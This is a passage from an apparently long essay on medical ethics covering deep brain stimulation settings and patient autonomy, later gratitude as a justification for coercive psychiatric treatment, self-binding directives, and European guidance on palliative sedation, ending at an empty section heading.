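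### The man who asked to be a little happier

The best-known dispute over a stimulator's setting involved a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. A few years earlier, surgeons had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, and his symptoms had improved. According to Nautilus, when he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one.

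| Volts | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy felt almost out of control, which made him anxious again. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which also saved battery power. The next day, before going home, he said that he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead, and asked for more current. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people need room for their moods to vary. The man gave in and went home. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and the clinic lost track of him.

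Synofzik discussed the case with Schlaepfer and the physician Joseph Fins in a 2012 paper, *How Happy Is Too Happy?* They saw no convincing objection in principle to making people happier with electrodes, even healthy people. They objected on practical grounds, because nobody had shown that a higher setting would do this man any good, a small increase can turn a pleasant mood into mania, and the treatment is expensive (according to Nautilus, $20,000 for the system and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital stay). They wanted doctors to judge a setting by how well the patient functions in different parts of his life. They thought doctors have no duty to exceed an established therapeutic level just because a patient asks, just as patients do not calibrate their own pacemakers.

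The pacemaker comparison is weak because patients cannot feel which heart rhythm is safe, but they know better than anyone how happy they are. The cost argument is also weak for someone who already has the implant and wants slightly more current. The risk of mania is a better reason to refuse, since this patient was already high at 4 volts and his doctor would not be there when he got home.

### Is feeling good the same as doing well?

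The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about another patient, a young woman whose compulsions had not improved after surgery, but who suddenly felt very happy at one setting of her stimulator. She asked him to keep it there. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. He thought it would be dangerous for doctors to start providing happiness instead of relieving suffering.

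Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, thinks the goals of medicine leave the question open, since they include quality of life and doctors already perform cosmetic surgery and prescribe beta blockers for stage fright. Her main argument is that feeling good differs from well-being, which is how well someone's life is going overall. She follows the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who held that people are doing well when they are satisfied with their lives, know the facts about those lives, and judge them by their own values. If the woman's compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends, and she knew that her good mood came from an electrode, she would probably conclude that her life had not really improved.

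Schermer concedes that being disabled and happy could well be better than being disabled and miserable. If the woman judged so with full information, the stimulation would have improved her well-being. Even then, Schermer thinks a doctor is not obliged to carry out a competent patient's wish, because respect for autonomy protects people from unwanted treatment without giving them a general right to treatment they want.

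This seems right as a general rule, but Denys's reason for switching off the device is less convincing. He contrasted happiness with the relief of suffering, yet Schermer notes that the compulsions apparently bothered the woman less. If suffering is distress that a person minds having, she was suffering less, though she was probably just as disabled. A better reason for changing the setting would have been that she might stop wanting help with her compulsions, as some lobotomy patients still had their delusions but stopped caring about them. The team could have tried other settings for some months and gone back to the one she liked if none worked.

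### What if the patient had the button?

The argument for letting patients choose their own setting is strongest for someone like the German man. He had tried every level and could describe each one. He made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal, so he was not euphoric when he asked, though the memory of euphoria from the day before may have influenced him. Doctors also have no agreed standard for how happy someone should be, and some people are cheerful all their lives without anyone proposing to treat them.

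Psychiatric illness alone does not disqualify a patient either. Beeker and colleagues cite research in which only 5.4% of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding of a treatment choice and 7.6% had impaired reasoning about it. They also mention a depressed woman who, on hearing that electroconvulsive therapy kills one patient in 3,000, said she hoped to be the one. Her consent was plainly invalid, but a doctor could find that out by questioning her.

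The main evidence against giving patients unlimited control is a case that Portenoy and colleagues published in 1986. Surgeons had put an electrode in a middle-aged American woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. She discovered that stimulation was sexually pleasurable, especially near full power. Over the next two years she spent whole days using the stimulator and lost interest in her husband and children. She stopped washing, developed an irregular heartbeat several times, and got an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back.

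Beeker and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that helps explain what went wrong. On his account, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. The woman who begged her family to take the stimulator away did not want the desire she was acting on, so giving her more control over the current reduced her control over her life. Nothing in the German man's request suggests that he was in the same position.

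Hers is also only one case, and her device rewarded every press. A constant setting offers no such reward, so someone who asks for a slightly higher voltage and leaves it alone for a month is much less likely to end up like her. This difference matters because patients may get more control over their stimulation. Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026) describes research on an implant that may let patients stimulate their own brains.

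A reasonable arrangement would give the patient a choice within a range. Synofzik could have offered the German man a slightly higher setting for two weeks, with an agreed limit and a relative ready to report if he stopped sleeping or started spending wildly. The relative would need some scrutiny too. Ford and Kubu observe that families gain or lose a good deal from these operations, and a tired carer may push for more risk than the patient would take. But the trial would have given Synofzik the evidence he said he lacked, and it might have kept the man coming to his check-ups.

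### Does stimulation change who someone is?

Some changes after DBS go well beyond mood. Schermer cites a 39-year-old woman with OCD who changed so much within a week that her parents said they "would have thought a miracle had happened" if she had been on a pilgrimage. Changes like this have led many ethicists to worry that stimulation alters people's personalities.

In *The burden of normality*, the philosopher Frederic Gilbert (2012) offers another explanation for some of the trouble patients have after surgery. He takes the idea from epilepsy surgery, after which many patients struggle to adjust to life without seizures. Someone who has been ill since her teens may have built her friendships and marriage around the illness, and used it as an excuse. If DBS cures her, her husband is no longer her carer, and people expect her to get a job. She may become angry or lost because the treatment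 succeeded, and preparation and counselling would help her more than lowering the current.

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen went further in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018). They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists were increasingly writing about changes to personality and the self, though very few first-hand studies supported their claims. Much of the literature relied on reports of single patients.

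One such patient shows how misleading these reports can be. A thrifty 63-year-old man with Parkinson's disease began gambling within a month of starting DBS. He ran up debts, had to sell his house and attempted suicide three times. Beeker and colleagues point out that the urge to gamble went away when doctors stopped one of his Parkinson's drugs, although the stimulation continued. The disease and its drugs can both loosen impulse control, so it is risky to draw conclusions about DBS from these patients. (Beeker and colleagues argue that DBS more often increases the autonomy of depressed people, who may want to get up and see friends but can't make themselves do it. Schlaepfer and Coenen, two of the three authors, have received support from a company that makes the devices.)

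In reply, Jonathan Pugh and four Oxford colleagues argued in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018) that the trials Gilbert's group called for may be unable to show whether DBS itself causes such changes. They also thought that patients and their families need to know whether a change such as recklessness is likely after surgery, and whether it matters, more than whether the stimulation or the patient's recovery directly causes it.

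There is little evidence that DBS changes most patients' personalities, and a consent form that warned of it in strong terms would mislead them. But there is very good evidence that DBS can change mood directly, since the German man's ratings rose and fell with the voltage in a single sitting. The cause of a change also matters more in deciding what to do next than Pugh's group allows. Turning down the current may stop recklessness that the current caused, but if a patient is struggling to adjust to being well, it will only bring back their symptoms.

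### Can doctors undo it?

Some effects of DBS are not reversible, although its supporters often call it reversible, in contrast to lesion surgery. The electrodes leave small scars in the brain. After more than four years of stimulation, some people with dystonia, a disorder of muscle tone, kept their improvement even when doctors turned the current off, possibly because their brains had reorganised. The two Oxford patients still had epilepsy with the current off.

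Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, defends the narrower claim that many effects of DBS on mood and movement can be reversed at will, at least in the short term, because they fade soon after someone switches off the current. He contrasts them with a cold, which is reversible only in the sense that it goes away in its own time.

Pugh thinks the reversibility of DBS matters mainly for autonomy. A patient cannot know beforehand what a very different mood will be like, but with DBS she can try it and then decide. She can also stop if a side effect she expected to tolerate turns out to be unbearable, which a lesion would not allow. Pugh admits that the comparison is less clear for well-being alone, because a lasting benefit from a lesion would be better than one that depends on batteries and further operations.

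His argument assumes that the patient can tolerate having the stimulator switched off. One of the Oxford patients switched his off because of seizures, and within weeks his pain was as bad as before the operation. Another patient, with Parkinson's disease, was manic with the current on and severely disabled with it off. Portenoy's patient could have stopped at any time but did not for two years, and her family could not get those years back. It is fair to tell patients that a doctor can usually stop the effects of the current, as long as they are also told that stopping may be very hard to bear.

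### What does a patient agree to when an algorithm sets the current?

An ordinary stimulator runs at the same setting until someone changes it, but in closed-loop stimulation an algorithm adjusts the current in response to signals from the brain. Scangos and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, tried this with a 36-year-old woman. For ten days they recorded from temporary electrodes and tested stimulation at various sites. Fast electrical activity in her amygdala accompanied worse symptoms, and stimulating her ventral striatum relieved them. They then implanted a device that detected this activity and responded by stimulating the ventral striatum for six seconds, up to 300 times a day. Her depression score soon fell from 33 to 14, and within months she had almost no symptoms.

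A team at Zhejiang University in China announced results from six patients given its brain implant on 24 November 2026. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six improved and five reached remission, with effects appearing in one to eight weeks. The team had no control group and had not published a paper, and its leader founded the company that plans to market the device. The earlier sham-controlled trials of ordinary DBS are a reason to treat such results with caution.

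The algorithm also has to detect distress from a signal that is only loosely related to it. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between slow rhythms in one of their target regions and patients' depression scores, which leaves most of the variation in symptoms unexplained. A device that relied on that signal alone would often deliver stimulation when a patient didn't need it and withhold it during distress.

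A more accurate signal would raise a different problem. Suppose the woman in the Scangos study loses her father. Activity in her amygdala may well rise, and the device cannot distinguish grief from a relapse. It could reduce her grief before she noticed how strong it was, and she could not know how she would have felt without it. With a constant setting, she can at least compare one month with another, and she herself reported that something was wrong.

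A patient with such a device therefore cannot consent to each burst of current. She consents to a rule, and her consent is informed only if she knows roughly which signal the device responds to, how much current it may deliver in a day, and who can change either. Her original consent seems to cover routine adjustments within those limits, much as consent to a drug covers small changes in the dose. If engineers want to use a new signal, raise the daily limit, or let the algorithm determine what counts as distress, doctors should ask for her consent again because she would be getting a different treatment.

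The consent process for one of the Oxford patients with epilepsy could serve as a model. Her doctors proposed an implant that could record her brain activity while stimulating it, so that they could find a safe dose. According to Maslen and colleagues, the doctors gave her an information sheet written for her case, which said that some risks were unknown. They planned three conversations with her, partly alone and partly with someone close to her, and asked her each time to explain the procedure and its risks in her own words. A clinic could repeat a shorter version of this process before each major software update.

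A patient who dislikes the effects of an update to her stimulator can complain or press a pause button. An update that leaves her content with everything, including the update itself, is a harder case because it partly causes her approval. Doctors therefore have reason to ask her before they install it, and to agree with her then on what would count as too much.

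## Does a patient's later gratitude justify changing what the patient feels?

Doctors who treat people against their will often expect them to be thankful once they recover. The American psychiatrist Alan Stone based a legal standard on this expectation in *Mental Health and Law* (1975), which became known as the "thank-you theory". Stone would have allowed compulsory treatment only for a severe illness that doctors can diagnose reliably, that will soon cause major distress, and that is the reason the patient refuses treatment. He also required that an effective treatment exist and that a reasonable person would accept it. Stone thought patients who met these conditions would later be grateful that somebody had overruled them.

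A treatment that changes how patients feel may also change how they judge the treatment. This is a problem for the theory that later gratitude justifies an intervention, which is attractive because it leaves the final judgment to the patient.

### How many patients are grateful?

In *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, Beck and Golowka (1988) interviewed 60 state hospital patients again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds were involuntary patients who had at first doubted that hospital would help them. Fifteen of these, or roughly four in ten, had come to see it as helpful.

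*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) followed a larger group in Pennsylvania and Virginia. Researchers interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission and 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said they had needed it. Only nine of 198 changed their minds in the other direction. However, some of the 64 had entered voluntarily, and 61% of those whom the state had committed still thought they had not needed it.

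European patients were somewhat more approving. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) reports that after three months, 847 of 1,353 involuntary patients in ten countries (63%) thought their admission had been right. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force, at 58% compared with 65%. The researchers had no answer from a third of the original 2,030 patients, so the true figure could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the missing patients approved, to 75%, if all of them did. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* cites an English study in which only 40% of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year felt their admission had been justified.

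About half of the people whom doctors treat against their will later think it was right, but fewer are grateful. In the American study, many patients came to think they had needed to be admitted, but patients' ratings of how coercive and unfair their admission had been did not soften. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found that two-thirds of involuntary patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought that such later approval did not cancel the patient's earlier refusal, but might show that doctors had been right not to give that refusal too much weight.

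*Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009), by Gareth Owen and colleagues, reports that most patients who regained decision-making capacity approved of their treatment, even if doctors had overridden their wishes. Approval was less common among those who did not regain it. Stone would have predicted this, but the link may be partly circular. Clinicians testing for capacity often ask whether patients accept that they are ill and that treatment could help, so someone who still rejects the diagnosis is more likely to fail.

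### When the treatment produces the approval

Suppose a hospital gave every patient a drug whose only effect was to make them glad they had taken it. All of them would approve, but their approval would not show whether they were better off.

Approval is evidence of benefit only if the patients a treatment helps are more likely to approve than the patients it harms. If 80% of the patients it helps approve and only 20% of those it harms do, one patient's approval multiplies the odds that the treatment helped her by four. But if the treatment also makes people easily satisfied, 99% of the patients it helps and 90% of those it harms might approve. Her approval would then multiply the odds by only 1.1. A complaint would be far more informative, because it would multiply the odds of harm by ten.

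Most treatments, such as removing an appendix, are unlikely to change how a patient later judges them, but treatments that act on emotion may. About half of Mirsky's psychosurgery patients said they would have the operation again. That is encouraging if the surgery did not alter their judgement, but Freeman's smiling patient with the coffee pot might well have said the same.

The American researchers tested a mild version of this worry. If treatment had simply brightened patients' moods, they should have looked back more kindly on everything about their admission, including the pressure on them and how fairly staff had behaved. They did not, so good cheer is unlikely to explain why half of them changed their minds about needing hospital. (Weeks of hearing from staff that they were ill might still have had something to do with it.)

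In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described a similar problem that arises without any drug or electrode. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that shifts to fit what a person can get without the person choosing or noticing the shift. A woman who can no longer feel much joy may likewise come to think that joy never mattered. Her contentment is real, but it is weak evidence of whether she lost something.

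Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by whether a preference reverses when circumstances change back. Someone who moves to a city and learns to love it will still prefer it after returning to her village, but if she had only adapted to the city, she will prefer the village again. Doctors can sometimes test a treatment this way by switching off a stimulator or tapering a drug, then asking the patient again whether they are grateful for it.

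### Approval before and after

A patient who is competent and informed gives doctors permission by agreeing to a treatment beforehand, though her agreement does not show that the treatment will do her good. Her later approval may show that it did, but it cannot give permission retroactively.

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed beforehand** | Doctors had permission, and the treatment probably helped. The approval adds little if the treatment produced it. | Doctors had permission to start, but they should stop if they can. Her regret is evidence against offering the treatment to similar patients. |
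| **Refused beforehand** | If she lacked decision-making capacity, her approval is some evidence that the doctors judged her interests correctly. If she had it, they wronged her even if she is better off. | Nothing she has said supports the treatment. It needs some other justification, such as saving her life when she could not decide. |

The American study asked patients twice whether they believed they needed hospital, which is a rough stand-in for approval. Of those patients, 189 said yes both times, nine said yes and then no, 33 said no and then yes, and 31 said no both times. The thank-you theory concerns only the 33, and it could succeed only if doctors could have told them apart from the 31. The severity of their symptoms at admission did not distinguish the two groups. Patients who had not felt coerced were more likely to change from no to yes (72%) than those who had (44%), which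 fits poorly with a theory about coercion.

The reason a patient refused treatment matters more than the patient's later gratitude. Suppose a man with OCD understands what a capsulotomy involves and refuses it, but surgeons operate anyway. He loses his obsessions and thanks them. The surgeons still had no right to operate, and his thanks would not entitle them to operate on another patient who refused.

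### The man who chose to be manic

Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a much harder case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A 62-year-old Dutchman had been receiving DBS for advanced Parkinson's disease for three years when the stimulation made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms, so he could live either in a nursing home with a clear mind or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move.

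His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because he had decision-making capacity only in that state. He chose to have it on. They then had him legally committed to a long-stay psychiatric ward, as he wished.

He is among the patients who agreed beforehand, and his doctors could not have learned much about whether he had chosen well from anything he said once he was manic. Manic people are often delighted with themselves, so the doctors should have expected him to be delighted whether or not his life was going well. If he had begged them to turn the current off, his plea would have been more informative, and a good reason to turn it off and ask him again.

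The doctors did not have to decide which state was the real him. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more authentic with the current on, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on her reading of the case, not on anything he said. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, describe an invented patient, Margaret, whose stimulator controls her epilepsy and who can weigh a complicated decision only when it is on. Her doctors should ask her with the current on, for the same reason the Dutch doctors asked their patient with it off.

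Doctors face a harder decision when a patient can decide in both states but chooses differently in each. They could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, her earliest choice or her latest one, or look for a treatment that she accepts in both states. Meier and D'Sa also suggest writing down her reasons in one state and showing them to her in the other. They admit that this may not settle the matter, since she is always either under stimulation or not and so has no neutral position from which to compare the two. It would still show her doctors whether she was responding to a fact about the treatment or only to her mood.

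The philosopher Walter Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, sees no sign that despair at being bedridden distorted the Dutchman's choice, and argues that a desperate person can still decide rationally. He is more troubled that the choice took away the man's ability to change his mind. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors had to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask again, unless the man, while competent, declined the offer. This seems right, because the pause would return him to bed only briefly, and without it a single decision would govern the rest of his life.

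Leentjens returned to the case with the ethicists Horstkötter and de Wert in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). They argue that a changed identity is not a harm in itself, since divorce and widowhood also force people to revise who they are. They judge the change by whether patients experience it as disruptive or liberating. But a manic man will probably find mania liberating, so their test has the same problem as the thank-you theory.

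### Can the earlier self be trusted?

Even if a patient's later approval is suspect, their earlier wishes may not be a sufficient guide. The patient may not have understood what they were choosing, and their wishes may have been a symptom of the illness.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that they would never go back. But they now have a vampire's tastes, and a human cannot know what being a vampire is like before becoming one. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about. She thinks people cannot rationally choose such an experience by imagining how much they would enjoy the result, though they may choose it to find out who they would become.

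Someone depressed since her teens may be in this position when surgeons offer her a stimulator. The Dutchman was not, because he had lived in both states. Nor was the German man, who had tried every voltage before he asked to be a little happier.

Illness makes the problem worse. A severely depressed patient may refuse treatment because she thinks she deserves to suffer, or accept it in the hope of dying, like the woman offered electroconvulsive therapy. Patients with anorexia often experience the illness as part of who they are, and treatment is partly meant to change the values behind their refusal. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* makes a similar point about psychiatric DBS, which may aim to change a patient's values or emotional responses. Deferring to the patient's earlier judgment in such a case would mean following values shaped by the illness. But her later judgment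 is no more neutral, because the treatment may have produced the values behind it.

There is too little evidence from patients with anorexia to settle this question. Yan, Yeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 papers for *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* and found that later gratitude is one of the main arguments for using force, but only three of the papers were empirical. Many of the patients interviewed for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* later accepted that they had needed inpatient or involuntary care, although most of what they said about it was negative.

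Many people with bipolar disorder have been ill and recovered several times, so they have a better claim to know both states. Some want to use a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. The patient agrees in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis and, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, cannot revoke the agreement in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

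Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons 565 people with the condition gave for their views. Of these, 463 (82%) supported such directives, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. But 12% rejected them, and two-fifths of that group said their thinking when unwell was valid too. Fewer than 6% of those contacted completed the survey, so support among patients in general could be quite different.

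A directive is most useful early in an episode, before the patient has spent her savings, but at that point she may still have decision-making capacity, in which case her refusal would ordinarily be decisive. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that doctors would usually be enforcing such contracts against someone who is most likely legally competent.

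The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of the earlier self even when it will never come back. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed thoroughly happy, and supposed that she had signed a directive, years earlier, refusing treatment for any other illness if she became demented. Dworkin thought doctors should follow it, because only the earlier Margo could judge what was good for her life as a whole. The law professor Rebecca Dresser objected that doctors who did so would be letting a contented woman die to honor values she no longer held.

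Self-binding is easier to defend in bipolar disorder than in Margo's case, because the patient who wrote the directive will probably recover within weeks and can then confirm or revoke it. A patient considering a lesion that might permanently dull her feelings is in a position closer to Margo's. Her prior consent is still necessary, since nobody else has a better right to decide, but it does not guarantee that she has chosen well.

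### When does later approval count as evidence?

A patient's later approval counts only if she has decision-making capacity when she gives it and can complain safely. An inpatient who wants to go home has reason to tell the staff they were right. The American researchers did better by interviewing people in confidence after discharge and making clear that the interviewers were not clinical staff.

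A patient's approval should also take the treatment's drawbacks into account. A woman on an antidepressant might say that she no longer cries at funerals and minds that, but would take the drug again because she can work. If she instead says that everything is fine, including the debts she ran up last month, her approval of the treatment means much less.

If it is safe to interrupt the treatment, she should still approve of it while she is off it. Meier and D'Sa warn that interruption may not be safe for a patient with severe depression. Her answer would also be hard to interpret, because a patient whose depression has returned may think that nothing ever helped. Her doctors can avoid these problems by asking her before treatment what would count as success. She might say that she wants to see her friends again and still be upset if one of them dies. A year later, she and someone who knows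 her well can compare her life with that description, which the treatment has not altered.

Researchers who judge a treatment by patients' approval also need to account for the patients who cannot answer. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports whether people would approve, looking back, of surgery for bleeding in the brain. All 27 patients who answered for themselves said yes, compared with only 25 of the 31 relatives or other representatives who answered for a patient.

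## When may doctors make a dying patient unconscious?

A patient whom doctors sedate until death cannot tell them afterwards whether they were right. Her consent beforehand therefore matters even more than usual, and so does her doctors' judgement that no milder treatment would help.

Doctors reserve palliative sedation for refractory suffering, meaning suffering that no available treatment can relieve within an acceptable time and without unacceptable harm. The sedation can be light, leaving the patient drowsy but able to talk, or deep and continuous, keeping the patient unconscious until death.

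### Sedation under the European framework

The European Association for Palliative Care first published guidance on sedation in 2009. *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with 42 statements on when and how to sedate.

Doctors and patients decide together whether suffering is refractory. According to the EAPC's summary, doctors judge whether it is treatable, and the patient judges whether it is intolerable. If she cannot take part, a legal representative or someone close to her judges in her place. Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010) had complained in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation* that the 2009 version left the relationship between refractory symptoms and intolerable suffering unclear. The new division is an improvement,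 since a patient cannot know whether another drug would ease her breathlessness and a doctor cannot know how bad it feels. But the doctor's judgement is still hard to check because, as Barry, Brodrick and colleagues (2025) note in *Palliative sedation at the end of life*, no standard tool exists for assessing refractory symptoms.

A patient with decision-making capacity should give informed consent to sedation, except in an unforeseen emergency. Her doctor explains the aims, methods, benefits and risks, in as much detail as she wants. If she can no longer decide, doctors look for an advance directive, or ask what she said earlier or would probably have wanted. The final text requires doctors only to consider an advance directive, whereas an earlier draft required them to respect it. If nobody knows what she wanted and she has no representative, doctors should by default keep her comfortable,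 with sedation if necessary.

Patients often cannot consent by the time they need sedation. Barry and colleagues report that the most common reason for sedation is terminal agitation, which is distress and restlessness in the last days of life and often impairs a patient's capacity to make decisions. They warn that staff who are unclear about their aims may sedate a patient to relieve her carers' distress, a risk that also exists when antipsychotics are used in dementia. Under the framework, doctors should raise the subject of sedation early, while the patient can still say what she wants. Several of the experts who worked on the framework were uneasy about raising it with people in the early stages of a disease.

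Doctors should usually try light sedation first. They can go deeper if it fails, if it clearly will not work in time, or in an emergency such as massive bleeding. The standard drug is midazolam, a fast-acting relative of Valium. The first dose is 2.5 mg under the skin for light sedation and 5 to 10 mg for deep sedation. Doctors can give another half of that dose after 20 minutes, and they follow the first dose with an infusion starting at 1 mg an hour. They adjust the infusion every hour or two, more slowly in patients who are frail, light or over 60. If 10 mg an hour is not enough, they can add a sedating antipsychotic, usually levomepromazine. The last step is the anaesthetic propofol, preferably under an anaesthetist's supervision. Doctors should not use opioids to sedate anyone, though they normally continue them for pain.

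A doctor or nurse checks the patient at least every 20 minutes until sedation is adequate. After that, a patient under continuous sedation needs at least three checks a day. Staff commonly measure sedation with a version of the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation?* explains that the scale runs from +4 for a combative patient to −5 for one who cannot be roused. In the final stage of life, staff need to monitor only the patient's comfort.

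Where possible, doctors should also plan to interrupt the sedation so that they can reassess the situation with the patient. *Palliative sedation*, the Swiss recommendations by Beauverd, Mazzoli and colleagues (2024), suggests giving a test dose of midazolam first to see how the patient finds it. Both measures let her try sedation before relying on it, much as a patient with a brain stimulator can try a setting. They are the closest this treatment comes to asking her afterwards whether she approves.

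Doctors decide whether to give fluids and nutrition separately from whether to sedate. A deeply sedated patient cannot drink. If she is likely to die within days, a drip will probably not change when she dies, but if she might have lived for months, withholding fluids would kill her. In Britain, according to Barry and colleagues, deep sedation without fluids and nutrition is poor practice and legally problematic for anyone with more than a week or two to live, and critics sometimes call it "slow euthanasia".

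The framework does not require patients to be within a set time of death. Surges and colleagues thought that requiring refractory suffering, proportionality and a separate decision on fluids made such a limit unnecessary. The Swiss recommendations restrict palliative sedation to the last four weeks of life, and continuous deep sedation to the last week at most. A fixed limit is easier to check, but it depends on a prediction that doctors often get wrong, and it could deny relief to someone whose suffering becomes refractory ten days before death.

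### How the experts reached agreement

Surges and colleagues used a Delphi process, in which experts rate a set of statements individually and then rate revised versions. They first split the 2009 guidance into 38 statements. A group of 31 experts, 25 of whom completed the survey, suggested changes and additions, which brought the total to 42. The researchers then invited 193 people to join a larger panel. Of the 91 who agreed, 66 completed the first round of ratings and 59 the second.

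In the first round, four statements fell short of the required 80% agreement. One listed the situations that justify sedation, and the other three concerned the choice between lighter, intermittent and deeper sedation. The researchers revised these along with 12 others that had drawn comments. In the end, at least 83% of those who rated each statement agreed with it.

This is good evidence of what European specialists consider acceptable, but weaker evidence that the practice is right. Doctors made up 41 of the 66 panellists in the first round, and only one was a legal expert. People who object to sedation in principle were probably less likely to join. The researchers also note that clinical trials are still lacking. The panel could not agree on a definition of the final stages of life. Some members wanted doctors to consult a palliative care specialist in every case, while others thought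 that would disadvantage patients in places with few specialists.

### How often do doctors do it?

Surges and colleagues estimate that palliative sedation precedes 10% to 18% of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe. But Barry and colleagues report that figures in the research literature range from 12% to 67%, which is too wide to be very useful.

The use of continuous deep sedation in the Netherlands more than doubled in ten years, according to *Continuous deep sedation at the end of life* (Heijltjes, van Thiel and colleagues, 2023). *Deep and continuous sedation until death in the French overseas departments* provides more recent data from a survey of doctors who had certified deaths.

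| Place | Deaths under continuous deep sedation | Deaths counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 8% in 2005, 18% in 2015 | All | Heijltjes and colleagues |
| Switzerland | 4.7% in 2001, 17.5% in 2013 | All | Beauverd and colleagues |
| French overseas departments | 11.8% in 2020–21 | Adult deaths that were not sudden | *Deep and continuous sedation until death in the French overseas departments* |

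These figures do not show that Dutch doctors sedate more readily than French ones, because researchers count deaths differently and doctors use the terms differently. The French figure leaves out sudden deaths, which raises the percentage, so it would be even lower if researchers had counted it the Dutch way. Beauverd and colleagues suspect that the Swiss figures are too high because some of the doctors surveyed misunderstood "continuous deep sedation". The Swiss recommendations also give regional figures of 24.4% in the German-speaking part, 26.9% in the French-speaking part and 34.4% in the Italian-speaking part. The national average of 17.5% is lower than all three, so the researchers must have calculated it differently. *Should continuous deep sedation until death be legally regulated in Switzerland?* calls international comparisons impossible, or at least imprudent.

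The changes within each country are more believable, because they are large and all increases. Some of the rise may still come from labelling, if doctors used to give dying patients more and more midazolam without calling it sedation and now call it that.

Patients cannot simply choose deep sedation in most places. *Experiences and perceptions of continuous deep sedation* explains that a Dutch patient can have it only if a doctor thinks the conditions are met. (France has given some dying patients a legal right to it since 2016.)

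### Does sedation shorten life?

Sedatives can slow breathing, so they could in principle hasten death. Comparing patients who had sedation with patients who did not can be misleading, because doctors sedate the people who are doing worst. *Survival Outcomes in Palliative Sedation Based on Referring Versus On-Call Physician Prescription* illustrates the problem. At a Spanish hospital in 2019, patients lived for a median of 25 hours after sedation began. The median was 30 hours when their regular doctor had prescribed it and 17 when an on-call doctor had, probably because on-call doctors were treating people who had suddenly deteriorated.

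*Propofol for palliative sedation*, a systematic review, finds that this problem prevents any firm conclusion about whether propofol affects survival. A randomised trial would solve it, but *Sedation at the end of life*, a study of Austrian palliative care units, argues that such a trial would be unethical because the control group would be left with untreated, intractable symptoms.

The evidence on whether sedation shortens life is fairly reassuring. In *General anaesthesia in end‐of‐life care*, Takla, Savulescu and colleagues (2021) report no significant difference in average survival between dying patients who received continuous deep sedation and those who did not. If doctors sedate the sickest patients, this comparison should make sedation look more dangerous than it is. A large effect is therefore unlikely, though sedation could still shorten some patients' lives by a few hours. This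 evidence applies only to careful use in people who are already close to death. Deep sedation without fluids would shorten the life of someone with months to live, and a large, fast dose of propofol can stop a patient's breathing.

### Are calm patients unaware?

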